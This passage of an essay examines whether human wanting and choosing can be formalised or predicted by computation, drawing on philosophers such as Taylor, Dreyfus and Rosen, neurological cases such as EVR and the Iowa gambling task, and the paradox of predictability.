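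The table could easily be turned into a program that stores some desires with their strengths, finds the strongest, and compares it with a second-order volition. Frankfurt puts no restriction on where that volition comes from. Second-order volitions, he writes, express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences". This makes them easy to formalise, but Watson objects that it also makes them too weak to show which desires are the person's own. A desire about a desire is one more desire, and has no special authority unless the person already identifies with it. Someone could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton addict is to his cravings. Frankfurt's answer is that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question arises. But if a programmer marked an entry "decisive", it would be odd to conclude that the machine had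 committed itself to anything.

### Noble and base

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, thought that Frankfurt had left out the kind of judgement that people make about their desires, which Taylor called strong evaluation. According to Meijer's *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018), the term first appears in Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976), later revised as *What is human agency?* (1977). The argument of the 1976 version, which Watson also reprinted, has three steps.

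Taylor begins with a "simple weigher" who is hungry but puts off lunch so that she can both swim and eat. She wants to do both, and only circumstances stop her doing them at once. Suppose she is also tempted to run away from some danger, but refuses because it would be cowardly. No change of schedule would let her run away and still be brave, because being brave partly consists in resisting such impulses. She can understand the pleasure of eating without knowing about swimming, but she could not understand courage without some idea of cowardice. When she rejects the impulse, she is judging what kind of person to be, regardless of how strong the impulse is.

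The words people use to describe their desires can change those desires. Taylor's example is a man who struggles with overeating and sees it as a matter of dignity and degradation. Someone persuades him that it is really about cholesterol, fitness and the risk of an early heart attack. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but his shame has gone or turned into something else, and he now has a different motive for stopping. Calling a table brown doesn't change the table, but the man's description of his motive helps make the motive what it is. He can still get it wrong. He may have carried a childhood fear of punishment over to food, or talked himself out of an ideal he found too demanding.

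Finally, people can question the terms in which they judge. Someone who wonders whether it would be honest to smuggle a radio through customs takes it for granted that honesty matters. If she begins to doubt whether it matters in the way she had supposed, she has no further language or fixed standard for settling the question, only an unclear sense of what is important, which she is trying to put into words. Taylor concludes that her deepest evaluations are always open to revision and that she is responsible for revising them. Without such evaluations, he says, she would break down as a person.

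Taylor does not mean that people make up their values. Sartre had described a young man in occupied France torn between staying with his ailing mother and leaving to join the Resistance. Sartre held that no reasoning could settle the matter, so the man simply had to choose. Taylor replies that if choosing created the two claims on the man, he could end his dilemma at any moment by cancelling one of them. The daughter likewise finds, rather than decides, that her mother has a claim on her, and she lies awake over what it amounts to. A formula that recorded only which option she picked would leave out the claim she was trying to understand correctly.

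An economist could respond by adding terms to the formula, but would still need the understanding Taylor describes to apply them. The formula could give acting like a coward a large negative value, or rule out base acts before weighing any others, and it would then rank the options as the person does. But somebody would have to say which acts are cowardly, including acts that nobody has thought of yet.

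The changing vocabulary is less of an obstacle than it looks. English has a finite alphabet, as a Turing machine does, and people still write new things in it. A program can also rewrite its own list of terms, so the overeater's conversation could be one more event that changes the list. Taylor would answer that the man has no rule for deciding which changes are improvements, and Taylor may well be right that the man could not state one. But that would rule out only what Turing called rules of conduct, and the man's rethinking could still follow laws of behaviour.

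### Finding out what one wanted

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence, argued that people often act without a stored description of their goal. Programs of the time, such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, started with such a description and worked to reduce the difference between it and the present situation. In Dreyfus's account, people often feel restless, try different things, recognise what they needed only when it satisfies them, and then say they had needed it all along.

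Dreyfus's example is a man who falls in love. Before he met the woman, his need was much vaguer, and meeting her made it a need for her in particular. Dreyfus, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Samuel Todes, treats this as a creative discovery, in which the man learns something about himself and also becomes a different person. If the need was not definite beforehand, no programmer could have stored it as a goal, however well the programmer knew him.

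Some cases of this kind are simply learning. A woman who first tries olives at thirty and loves them had no stored goal of eating olives, but her palate may already have been disposed to love them. Engineers build learning machines that work the same way. A reward function gives the machine a number at each step. The machine starts with no record of which actions bring high numbers and learns this by trial.

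Dreyfus could reply that the reward function is itself a stored goal, and that the lover's standard of satisfaction changed when he met her. This version of the argument is better, because perhaps nothing about the man beforehand settled that he would love this woman and not her sister. Yet a simple rule can also produce a new and specific want. Newly hatched goslings follow the first moving thing they see, and some followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. Their attachment to him came from a general disposition and an encounter, not from a picture of him already in their heads. Falling in love is more complicated, but Dreyfus's description of it fits a process of that type quite well. He also held that only a creature with a living body has needs at all, but that is a separate claim and depends on biology.

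### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discussed decisions that the chooser knows may change what she wants. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what being a mother will be like for her, so she can't say how much she would value it. Having the child may also change her preferences, so even a confident answer now might not be her answer in two years.

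Giving up work to nurse a parent could be like this. Suppose the daughter now values her job at 8 and caring for her mother at 5 (the numbers are invented), but after a year of caring she would value the job at 4 and the caring at 9. She would think she had chosen well either way, because her values would stay the same if she kept the job and change if she resigned. Which option she wants more therefore depends on which one she chooses.

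A formula can contain both sets of numbers and a rule for how a year of caring changes the first into the second. Skira's term for past care already does this in part. An observer with the right rule could predict both her choice and how she would feel about it afterwards. But the numbers do not determine which set she should use when she decides. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed weighting and combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, but she would then have to decide on the weights.

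Her ignorance of what caring is like is easier to deal with. She could ask people who have done it, or read surveys of them. L. A. Paul objects that if she let the surveys decide, she would be setting aside her own point of view on her own life. That is a serious worry about how to live, but it isn't an obstacle to predicting what she will do.

### People who do not live life as a whole

The idea that acts express a whole life may fit some people better than others. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the British philosopher Galen Strawson distinguished people who think of themselves as having been there in the past and going on into the future from people who do not. He called the second group Episodic and counted himself among them. He knows that he has a past but has no sense of his life as a story. He criticized Taylor, among others, for claiming in later work that people must understand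 their lives as narratives.

Strawson's objection does not refute strong evaluation itself, since an Episodic person can despise cowardice today without connecting it to anything he did at school. Other critics have challenged that idea more directly. *Human agents as strong evaluators* defends Taylor against possible counterexamples from Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston, and argues that people without any framework of strong evaluations would be in crisis.

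Bergson is less vulnerable to this objection, because he did not claim that people must think about their past to act from it. Strawson agrees that the past can shape someone who never thinks about it, as years of practice shape a musician's playing even if she remembers none of her lessons. But if this is how an act expresses a whole life, it does so by having that life among its causes, and as the row of digits showed, a result can depend on every one of its causes and still be computable.

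### Which kinds of capture the arguments affect

Taylor's argument is the most damaging to the idea of representing a person's wants as a table of weights. Such a table suits someone who has settled what matters to her, and he gives good reason to think that people seldom have. Dreyfus and L. A. Paul add that the table may have to change just when she most needs it, as she meets something new or becomes a different person. All three leave room for a formula that describes how the table changes, but such a formula would be close to a simulation of the person, and she could not consult it as a statement of what she wants.

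Bergson argued against prediction, and at most he rules out easy, infallible prediction of a few great decisions. He leaves simulation open unless feelings do something that no physical description could capture. His argument also implies that if reproducing all of Peter's states would turn Paul into Peter, a complete enough reproduction of a will would itself be a will. Bergson would have denied that a computer could get that far, because it works with symbols of feelings rather than having feelings. Harnad said much the same about simulated comets, but Bergson gives no argument for his denial that would persuade Chalmers.

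## The argument from biology, and patients whose wanting changed

Dreyfus held that only a creature with a living body has needs. The American philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979): "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He argued that people can follow a story about shame or pride because such things matter in their own lives. His argument doesn't explain why anything matters to a living thing, but some biologists and philosophers think metabolism does. Neurologists have studied patients whose wants or choices changed after an injury, a drug or an electric current, and these cases show more about which parts of a living body the will depends on.

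### Why things matter to a bacterium

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) starts from a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes fats and proteins. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. The membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what passes in and out, and the membrane itself consists of fats and proteins that the metabolism made. Each part thus depends on the others for its existence. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production, and a cell must work constantly at it to stay alive.

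Because a cell can fail to keep itself going, some things are good for it and others are bad. Jaeger concludes that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is pursuing a goal of its own. An algorithm's goals come from the people who supply its instructions, data and target. Someone can also store, erase and reload it without harming it. Nothing is at stake for it, so in Jaeger's view it "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". He applies this to large language models (AI systems trained to predict text) and to robots, whose software did not build the motors it controls.

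The claim about where goals come from is weaker than it looks. The daughter did not choose to feel hunger or to become attached to her mother; both came from natural selection and her upbringing. If a goal with an outside source can't be one's own, then these are not hers. Jaeger could reply that eating is her goal because she will die if she doesn't eat, wherever the appetite came from. That is a better argument, but it depends on the program having nothing to lose, not on a programmer having written its target.

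Being easy to store doesn't show that a program needs nothing. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in moss, can dry out until their metabolism nearly stops and revive in water years later, yet they still have needs. The difference is that a revived tardigrade has to find food, while people who want a program to run supply its electricity.

Many human wants also have little to do with staying alive. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring and other relatives, and treats suicide as a special case in which people must work hard to overcome the instinct to survive. His explanation fits a parent better than a daughter who gives up her wages for a mother long past having children. *Transforming Agency* (2024), on whether language models are agents, describes a person's agency as resting partly on a mesh of habits that maintains its own identity and has goals beyond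 biological values. On that view, a person may fight to preserve a way of life as well as a body. But habits are patterns of activity, so it is less obvious that only living matter could have them.

Jaeger also has to explain how needs become wants. He says that a bacterium has goals without any intention or awareness. If its swimming counts as wanting, wanting can be much less than what kept the daughter awake for a month. If it doesn't count, being alive is not enough for wanting, and we need to know what else is required and why only living things could have it. We can't conclude that wanting requires life just because everything we are sure has wants is alive, since until the twentieth century everything that could play chess was alive too. Jaeger does not rule out artificial agents altogether, but he expects that if anyone makes one, it will come from a biological laboratory.

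### Noticing what matters

So far the argument concerns only whether a machine could have a will. Even if it is right, a program without wants might still simulate the daughter perfectly. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that no program could, because living things have to judge what is relevant and an algorithm can't fully reproduce that judgement.

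They contrast small worlds with large ones, terms they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, where the rules fix every possible move in advance. The daughter lives in a large world, where she has to pick out the facts that matter before she can weigh them. Her mother's diagnosis bears on her decision, and so perhaps does the way her mother said "I'm fine" on the telephone, but the colour of the telephone does not.

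Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why choosing what is relevant can't be an algorithm. Nobody could list in advance everything that might turn out to matter. Relevant things share no property by which a program could recognise them. And if we treat the choice of relevant facts as a search for the best selection, we must first decide which selections to search through, which is another choice about relevance, and so on for ever.

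Their own example refutes the last of these reasons. A bacterium distinguishes food from poison without first deciding which chemicals to consider. It has receptors for some and not for others, because its ancestors with those receptors survived. An inherited mechanism therefore stops the regress, and a program could likewise start with a filter it did not choose. A program also doesn't need a list of everything it may encounter or produce, since one that counts upwards will eventually write numbers that nobody has written before.

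They also reply that life keeps generating new possibilities, and that no formal description could specify all of them in advance. They accept that a program can imitate judging relevance, and claim only that it will always miss some part of the process. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the same theory into computational principles for handling more information than a reasoner can hold in mind at once. They would call success at this imitation, so it would not refute them. But that makes their claim difficult to test, because they don't name anything an organism does that no program could do.

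### Rosen's circle

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen did offer a proof. In *Life Itself* (1991) he argued that a system which produces all its own working parts has no computable model. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) restate his scheme in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, and then answer it. The scheme consists of three equations:

f(A) = B

Φ(B) = f

B(f) = Φ

A is the material and energy that an organism takes in. The metabolism, f, turns A into B, the resulting network of chemical reactions. Something must keep rebuilding the metabolism, and Rosen called this Φ, or repair. Something must also make Φ, and something else must make that. Rosen avoided an endless series by proposing that B, which the organism already produces, makes Φ. He called the result closure to efficient causation, using Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever makes a thing,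 as a sculptor makes a statue.

Rosen argued that a computer model would have to represent B the product and B the maker as separate parts. That maker would then need its own maker, and the endless series would return.

Mossio and colleagues reply in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can compute exactly what Turing machines can. A function in this language can take any function as its input, including itself. They first combine the three equations into one:

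f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Here fA means f applied to A. The equation can be solved even though f appears on both sides, just as x = x/2 + 3 has the solution 6. Putting 6 into the right-hand side gives 6 back, so 6 is called a fixed point. The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that finds a fixed point for any function. If G is the function that turns f into the right-hand side, then G leaves YG unchanged, so f = YG solves the equation. B and Φ follow from f. In a computer, this would be a program f that writes a program B, which writes a program Φ, which writes f again. Programmers use the same kind of circularity when they define a function in terms of itself.

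This refutes the claim that nobody could simulate such a circle, though Mossio and colleagues admit that their solution has little biological interest. They also accept a narrower version of Rosen's point. He distinguished a simulation from a model, which must have a part that makes things wherever the organism has one. In a Turing machine only the reading head makes anything, and no program has ever built its own reading head. Mossio and colleagues add that a full model of life may be uncomputable for other reasons, such as chaotic dynamics, but say nobody has a formal argument for this.

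Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, call the closure itself uncontroversial and trace the dispute to the claim about simulation. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that enactivists, who explain the mind by the activity of a living body, should not rely on Rosen. Rosen's proof assumes that a model of a living system can ignore both time and the system's material, and enactivists reject both assumptions. Jaeger conceded in 2023, citing Mossio and colleagues, that programs can reproduce this circular organisation. In 2024, he and his colleagues still called Rosen's reasoning mathematically rigorous, but took it to mean that any computation of an organism must be incomplete.

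None of this answers Haugeland's complaint. Three programs that keep writing one another do not rebuild the computer they run on, and switching it off does not harm them as starvation harms an organism. Mossio and colleagues remove an obstacle to simulating a will, but the simulation still might not want anything.

### Unpredictability as a trace of motive

In *Irruption Theory*, Froese (2023) thinks that enactivists have explained why things matter to an organism but not how their mattering affects what it does. If neural firing fully explains how the daughter's hand moves as she signs her letter, then her reasons seem to make no difference to the movement. He doesn't want to solve this by saying that her reasons are some process in her brain.

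He assumes instead that motives as such affect the body, that nobody can measure how they do so, and that the body's physical state does not completely determine behaviour. From this he hypothesises that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it. Someone recording the daughter's brain would see activity they could not have predicted from earlier recordings, but not the motive itself. Froese calls such a disturbance an irruption. He expects irruptions to appear as higher entropy, or greater uncertainty about the next state, in the brain activity of people who are more involved in what they are doing. *Irruption and Absorption*, which develops the theory, adds that bodily processes should vary less in step with one another during an irruption.

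Froese cites findings that fit his view. Neural entropy was low in dreamless sleep, high under psychedelic drugs, and higher when a task required people to track more features. But there are simpler explanations. A brain tracking more things will probably pass through more states, whether or not physics determines each one. Turing's program on the Manchester computer was also unpredictable, though its rules fixed every reply. Since Froese assumes that nobody can measure how a motive acts, no recording could distinguish a motive from ordinary noise. He acknowledges that he offers no mechanism and that giving one may be impossible in principle.

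A further difficulty is that irruptions have no direction in Froese's theory. They loosen whatever the body is doing, and its habits and history then settle what it does next. So the motive would not explain why the daughter resigned instead of asking for a month's leave. To show that undirected disturbances can help, Froese points to simulated neural networks that are occasionally reset to an arbitrary state. The networks learn from where they settle each time and gradually find better solutions. A random number generator can produce those resets. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, which applies the theory to pairs of people, places its assumptions close to libertarianism about free will, the view that we are free and that determinism is false. Random resets would not meet the usual libertarian requirement that the person settle which act she performs.

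### A man who could reason but not choose

Patients with brain damage provide more direct evidence about what choosing requires. In *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985), the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, a successful accountant with a wife and two children. When he was 35, he had surgery to remove a large tumour and lost much of the lower, inner part of both frontal lobes.

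Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he put his savings into a business with a partner his family had warned him about, and went bankrupt. He lost one job after another. His wife divorced him, and he remarried against advice, but that marriage soon ended too. He also struggled with small decisions. He could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant, comparing the seating, menu and management and driving past each place to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide.

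EVR still knew how people ought to behave. In *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge* (1991), Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him hypothetical social problems, and he suggested solutions and foresaw consequences at least as well as healthy people. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient called Elliot, generally taken to be EVR, who said at the end of a similar session that he still wouldn't know what to do. Elliot also said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did.

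EVR's case counts against Chernyshevsky's heroes, who expect careful calculation to produce a decision. It fits better with the view of Dostoevsky's narrator, who put reason at a twentieth of his capacity for life. EVR's evenings in the car also closely resemble the endless search that Jaeger and colleagues expect of a reasoner with no sense of what matters. But he had lost a particular region of the brain, and a simulation could include whatever that region does. Damasio suggested that it attaches bodily reactions, which he called somatic markers, to options. When someone considers an option that once turned out badly, a change in heartbeat or sweating marks it as bad before she has reasoned about it. A marker that makes an option more or less attractive is fairly easy to represent, because a utility function could add or subtract an amount for it.

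One patient's case can't establish a theory, and nobody had tested EVR's decisions before the operation. Damasio's group therefore designed an experiment they could run with other patients.

### The Iowa gambling task

The task first appeared in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), by Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa. Players start with 2,000 dollars of play money and draw cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

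| Deck | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| B | $1,000 | One of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $500 | Five, totalling $250 | Gains $250 |
| D | $500 | One of $250 | Gains $250 |

Players do not see this table. Healthy people generally move towards C and D, while EVR and patients with similar damage kept returning to A and B.

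In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), the group measured sweating in ten healthy players and six patients, and stopped them at intervals to ask what they understood about the game. The healthy players began to sweat before drawing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. Three of them never worked out the game but still chose well. The patients did not sweat beforehand, and three of them kept drawing from the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

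Other researchers have challenged almost every step from these results to the theory. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well usually knew enough to justify their choices. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks pay well at first, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When they rearranged the cards so that penalties came early, patients with this kind of damage did as well as healthy people. These patients may therefore have trouble giving up an earlier preference, which would explain their difficulty without a missing bodily signal. Healthy players are also an imperfect standard of comparison, because many of them like deck B, where the penalty is large but rare.

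Nicola North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001) tested the role of the body by giving the task to people with spinal cord injuries at the neck, who have much less feeling below the injury. These patients did no worse than uninjured players. Damasio's theory can accommodate this result, because other nerves still connect the body to the brain, and because he allows that the brain may sometimes act as if the body had reacted. But if the brain can simulate a bodily reaction, such as a racing heart, then the living body is less essential to choosing, and a program might be able to use a similar simulation.

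The three patients who understood the decks and still chose badly remain striking, although three is a small sample. Knowing which option is better seems separable from being moved to take it. The experiment doesn't show that being moved to act is beyond computation, and a gambling game with pretend money is very different from deciding whether to leave a job.

### Wants that came with a prescription

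While EVR could no longer settle on what he wanted, some people with Parkinson's disease have acquired a new want. The disease destroys cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors. In *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (2005), M. Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described eleven patients who began to gamble compulsively while taking these drugs. In seven, the gambling began within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose. In the other four, it began later but stopped after they came off the drug.

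Eleven clinic patients can't show how common this is. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying, sex and eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1 per cent of those taking dopamine agonists and in 6.9 per cent of the rest. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Most people who took the drugs developed none of these problems. But the difference between the groups, together with the cases where gambling stopped when patients stopped taking the drug, makes it hard to believe that the drugs played no part.

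Part of the explanation may be computational. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) showed that dopamine cells in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward does not come. This matches the prediction error used in some learning programs, which is the actual result minus the expected one. These programs raise their estimate of an option after a positive error and lower it after a negative one.

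With invented numbers, we can see what a drug might do to such a learner. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether a gambler wins or loses 10, and that V is her estimate of what a round is worth. Over many rounds V settles near 0, which is correct. Now suppose that a drug halves every negative error, because the dopamine signal can't fall as far as it should. V then stops drifting where the typical rise after a win equals the halved fall after a loss:

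10 − V = ½(10 + V)

This gives V = 3⅓, so she now values a game that pays nothing on average. Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly (2004) built a more detailed model of this type. It predicted that Parkinson's patients would learn more from good outcomes when on their medication and more from bad ones when off it, and the researchers found this pattern in an experiment.

So a change in one signal may be enough to give someone a new want, and a simple formula can describe part of how this happens. This counts against the idea that wanting is too unified to analyse. It doesn't show that a program that computes a prediction error wants anything. The formula also doesn't describe what the want is like for a patient who hates his gambling, who is in much the same position as Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

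### Johnny Cash and the electrode

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery under the skin. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (2014), by Mariska Mantione and colleagues in Amsterdam, describes Mr B., a man of about sixty who had lived with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for more than forty years until stimulation relieved it. He had never cared greatly about music, though he liked the Rolling Stones. Some months after the operation he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, and after that he listened only to Cash. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

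This is one patient, and nobody tested him without his knowing whether the current was on. Still, his old taste returned whenever the current failed, which is better evidence than a single change would be, since people often take up a new singer for no medical reason. Another man with the same electrode would probably not have become devoted to Johnny Cash. The new taste presumably also depended on Mr B.'s ear, his past, and what the radio happened to play. His liking may well have expressed his whole life, as Bergson would have insisted, but a change in one small part of his brain could still switch it off.

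Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported a more serious case in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. Their patient was a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. With the stimulator on, he could move but was manic and unfit to decide on his own treatment. With it off, he was lucid but confined to bed. The doctors found no setting that avoided both problems, so they switched the stimulator off and asked him which state he preferred. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. An observer could record what he wanted in each state, but would still need a reason to let the choice he made while lucid determine his treatment while manic. His doctors relied on his lucid choice because only then was he competent to consent. They could not have established that competence was the right test by measuring how strongly he wanted anything in either state.

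## Theorems about predicting and computing a choice

Drugs and electrodes can change what a patient wants, so desires have causes that doctors can sometimes find. But someone who knew every cause of a choice might still be unable to predict it. The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* thought that a man who saw the formula for his own choices would defy it, and in the 1960s philosophers turned a version of this idea into a proof. Others have looked for limits on prediction in Gödel's theorem, Turing's work on programs that never stop, and quantum physics.

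### The paradox of predictability

The simplest version of the proof comes from the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, who published it in 2010. Suppose that a computer must predict at noon which of two buttons, 0 or 1, a woman will press at one o'clock. Call the prediction P and her act A. The computer succeeds if P = A. But it shows her the prediction, and she always presses the other button, so A = not-P. Together these give

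P = not-P

which has no solution. In numbers, not-P is 1 − P, and P can equal 1 − P only if P is ½, but there is no button marked ½. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and they call the woman a contrapredictive agent. More knowledge or computing power would not help the computer, because it has to print 0 or 1 and either will be wrong.

Suppose the computer prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Then P = 0 and she presses 1, and anyone who knows about the default and her habit can foresee both. The computer could even store the correct forecast that she will press 1, but if it printed that forecast, she would press 0.

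Rummens and Cuypers therefore separate external prediction, by an observer outside the world who affects nothing in it, from embedded prediction, by something inside it. Let U be the initial state of a deterministic world. U fixes both the printed prediction P and the act A, so P = g(U) and A = h(U) for some functions g and h. An external observer makes a separate forecast, P\*, which must equal A. These three equations have three unknowns, P, A and P\*, and always have a solution. Embedded prediction instead requires P = A, but the first two equations already determine both P and A. Whether they match depends on the world, and they never match in this woman's case.

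Embedded predictions still often succeed. Astronomers live inside the universe and can predict where Jupiter will be, because their calculations have almost no effect on Jupiter. Similarly, a colleague who guesses that the daughter will resign, and tells nobody, has little effect on her decision.

An agent does not have to be human or clever to be contrapredictive. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with two lights that flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green if someone feeds it "red". A one-line program can do the same by subtracting its input, 0 or 1, from 1 and printing the result. Nobody can give the program a correct prediction of its output, although anyone who reads the line knows how it will respond to each input. Dostoevsky's man defies a prediction to prove that he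 is not a piano key, but a simple machine could defy it too.

### Scriven's argument and the race to finish

The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), accepted that a forecaster can usually prevent someone from defying a prediction by keeping it secret. But he tried to show that in some situations nobody could make a correct prediction, even in secret.

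Scriven called a person contrapredictive if surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. The man with the cakes and the folly qualifies, since defiance was worth 9 to him and his options differed by 7. He supposed that this person knows what information the predictor has and has time to work out what follows from it. If it followed that she would choose a certain act, she would discover this and choose another. The information must therefore lead to a false prediction or to none at all. Similarly, a driver turned down by an insurer because of a bad record can infer, without being told, that the insurer thinks he is likely to crash again, and he may start to drive more carefully.

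Scriven compared his result to Gödel's. Psychologists who learned more about a person could make new predictions, but that person could defy those too once she had the same knowledge. He concluded that psychologists could never predict everything other psychologists do. He added that God can know what we will do only by hiding it from us, or by taking away our ability to want to defy him.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had unknowingly assumed that both the predictor and the person trying to avoid prediction can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including what she will calculate, and she has to repeat the predictor's calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that each needs at least one more step than the other performs. A predictor with 1,001 steps beats an avoider with 1,000, and an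 avoider with 1,002 beats that predictor, but they can't both have enough steps. For every avoider there could then be a predictor who succeeds, and for every predictor an avoider who escapes, but Scriven needed a single avoider who could escape every predictor. Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider who could calculate for as long as she liked. If the predictor could do the same, neither might ever finish, and Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

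The version with the buttons avoids this objection. The computer must print its prediction at noon, and the woman doesn't repeat its work. She reads one digit and presses the other button, however long the computer took. A predictor could still succeed by waiting until she had no time to react, but Rummens and Cuypers reasonably say this would hardly count as predicting.

They also find a mistake in Scriven's reasoning. He showed at most that nobody in the situation he describes could deduce the act from the information without upsetting the result, but he concluded that the information does not imply the act. In a deterministic world, full information does imply it, and an external observer could make the deduction.

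Their own version, however, gives up Scriven's claim about secret predictions. A psychologist who knows about the default can secretly write down "1" and be right. The woman might want to defy him too, but Scriven noted that a person with n options can falsify at most n − 1 predictors. With two buttons, she cannot prove both the computer and the psychologist wrong if they disagree.

### What the paradox has to do with freedom

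Ismael argues that a deterministic world could not contain a predictor that knows everything it needs to know, because a list of past events, however long, fixes what happens next only if nothing is missing from it. Something missing might interfere, and nobody inside the world can check that the list is complete. Relativity makes the problem worse because nothing travels faster than light, so tomorrow's events may depend on things too far away to have had any effect here today.

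This explains why Laplace's intelligence could not live among us, but we don't need it to explain the box with the lights, which even a forecaster with complete information would fail to predict. Ismael explains the box by what she calls interference, meaning that the forecast is one of the causes of the event. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, looks to the laws of nature instead. On the view Dorst defends, laws are patterns in everything that ever happens and do not make anything happen, so a predictor who is going to meet a contrapredictive box cannot already know all the laws. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), whose case Dorst calls compelling, think that no explanation is needed, because it is logically impossible for a fully informed predictor to meet such a box.

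If Garrett and Joaquin are right, we can learn nothing about free will from the paradox. Rummens and Cuypers also deny that freedom depends on being unpredictable. They argue that the box has no freedom even though it is unpredictable, and that a man who helps his neighbour mend a shed is no less free if someone predicted that he would.

Rummens and Cuypers do suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions about themselves. The box defies every prediction, whereas a person can ask why someone is making the prediction and defy it only if she finds a good reason. The daughter's brother might tell her, "You'll resign, you always give in." She might decide that he is manipulating her and stay in her job for another year. This is closer to what most people mean by freedom than automatic contrariness is. But her reaction could still follow from earlier causes, as Rummens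 and Cuypers accept, so this kind of control will satisfy only those already willing to be compatibilists. A program could also follow such a rule if it could recognise manipulation.

Ismael draws no conclusion about free will, but she uses interference to explain what deciding is like. If someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks a decision is like this. A woman who says "I'm going to be sick" is predicting this from how she feels. When the daughter says "I'm going to resign", she doesn't need evidence about herself in the same way, because settling on it helps to make it true, while her colleague has to guess.

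### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

A public forecast can still be right if people respond to it less sharply than the box does. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public forecast can come true even though it changes what people do, and the economist Herbert Simon published a closely related answer the same year. *Performative Prediction* (2023) expresses the idea with a response function R, where R(f) is what happens after someone publishes the forecast f. A public forecast is correct when f = R(f), and such a value is called a fixed point of R.

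Suppose that people are less inclined to vote when they hear that many others will, so that turnout is 0.7 − 0.4f. A forecast of 70 per cent produces a turnout of 42 per cent, and a forecast of 30 per cent produces 58 per cent. To find a forecast that confirms itself, the pollster solves

f = 0.7 − 0.4f

which gives 1.4f = 0.7, or f = 0.5. If she announces 50 per cent, 50 per cent will vote.

Simon used a drawing to show that such a point must often exist. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the result up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve for R must start on or above the diagonal at the left edge and end on or below it at the right edge, because turnout cannot be less than 0 or more than 1. If R is continuous, meaning its curve has no jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere.

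There may be more than one fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true when people believe it. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they believe a forecast that it is safe, it survives. A forecaster who knows this can make either forecast come true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives a condition that guarantees only one fixed point, which is that any change in the forecast always changes the result by less than some fixed fraction, below 1, of that change. The turnout example meets this condition because the result changes by only 0.4 times as much as the forecast.

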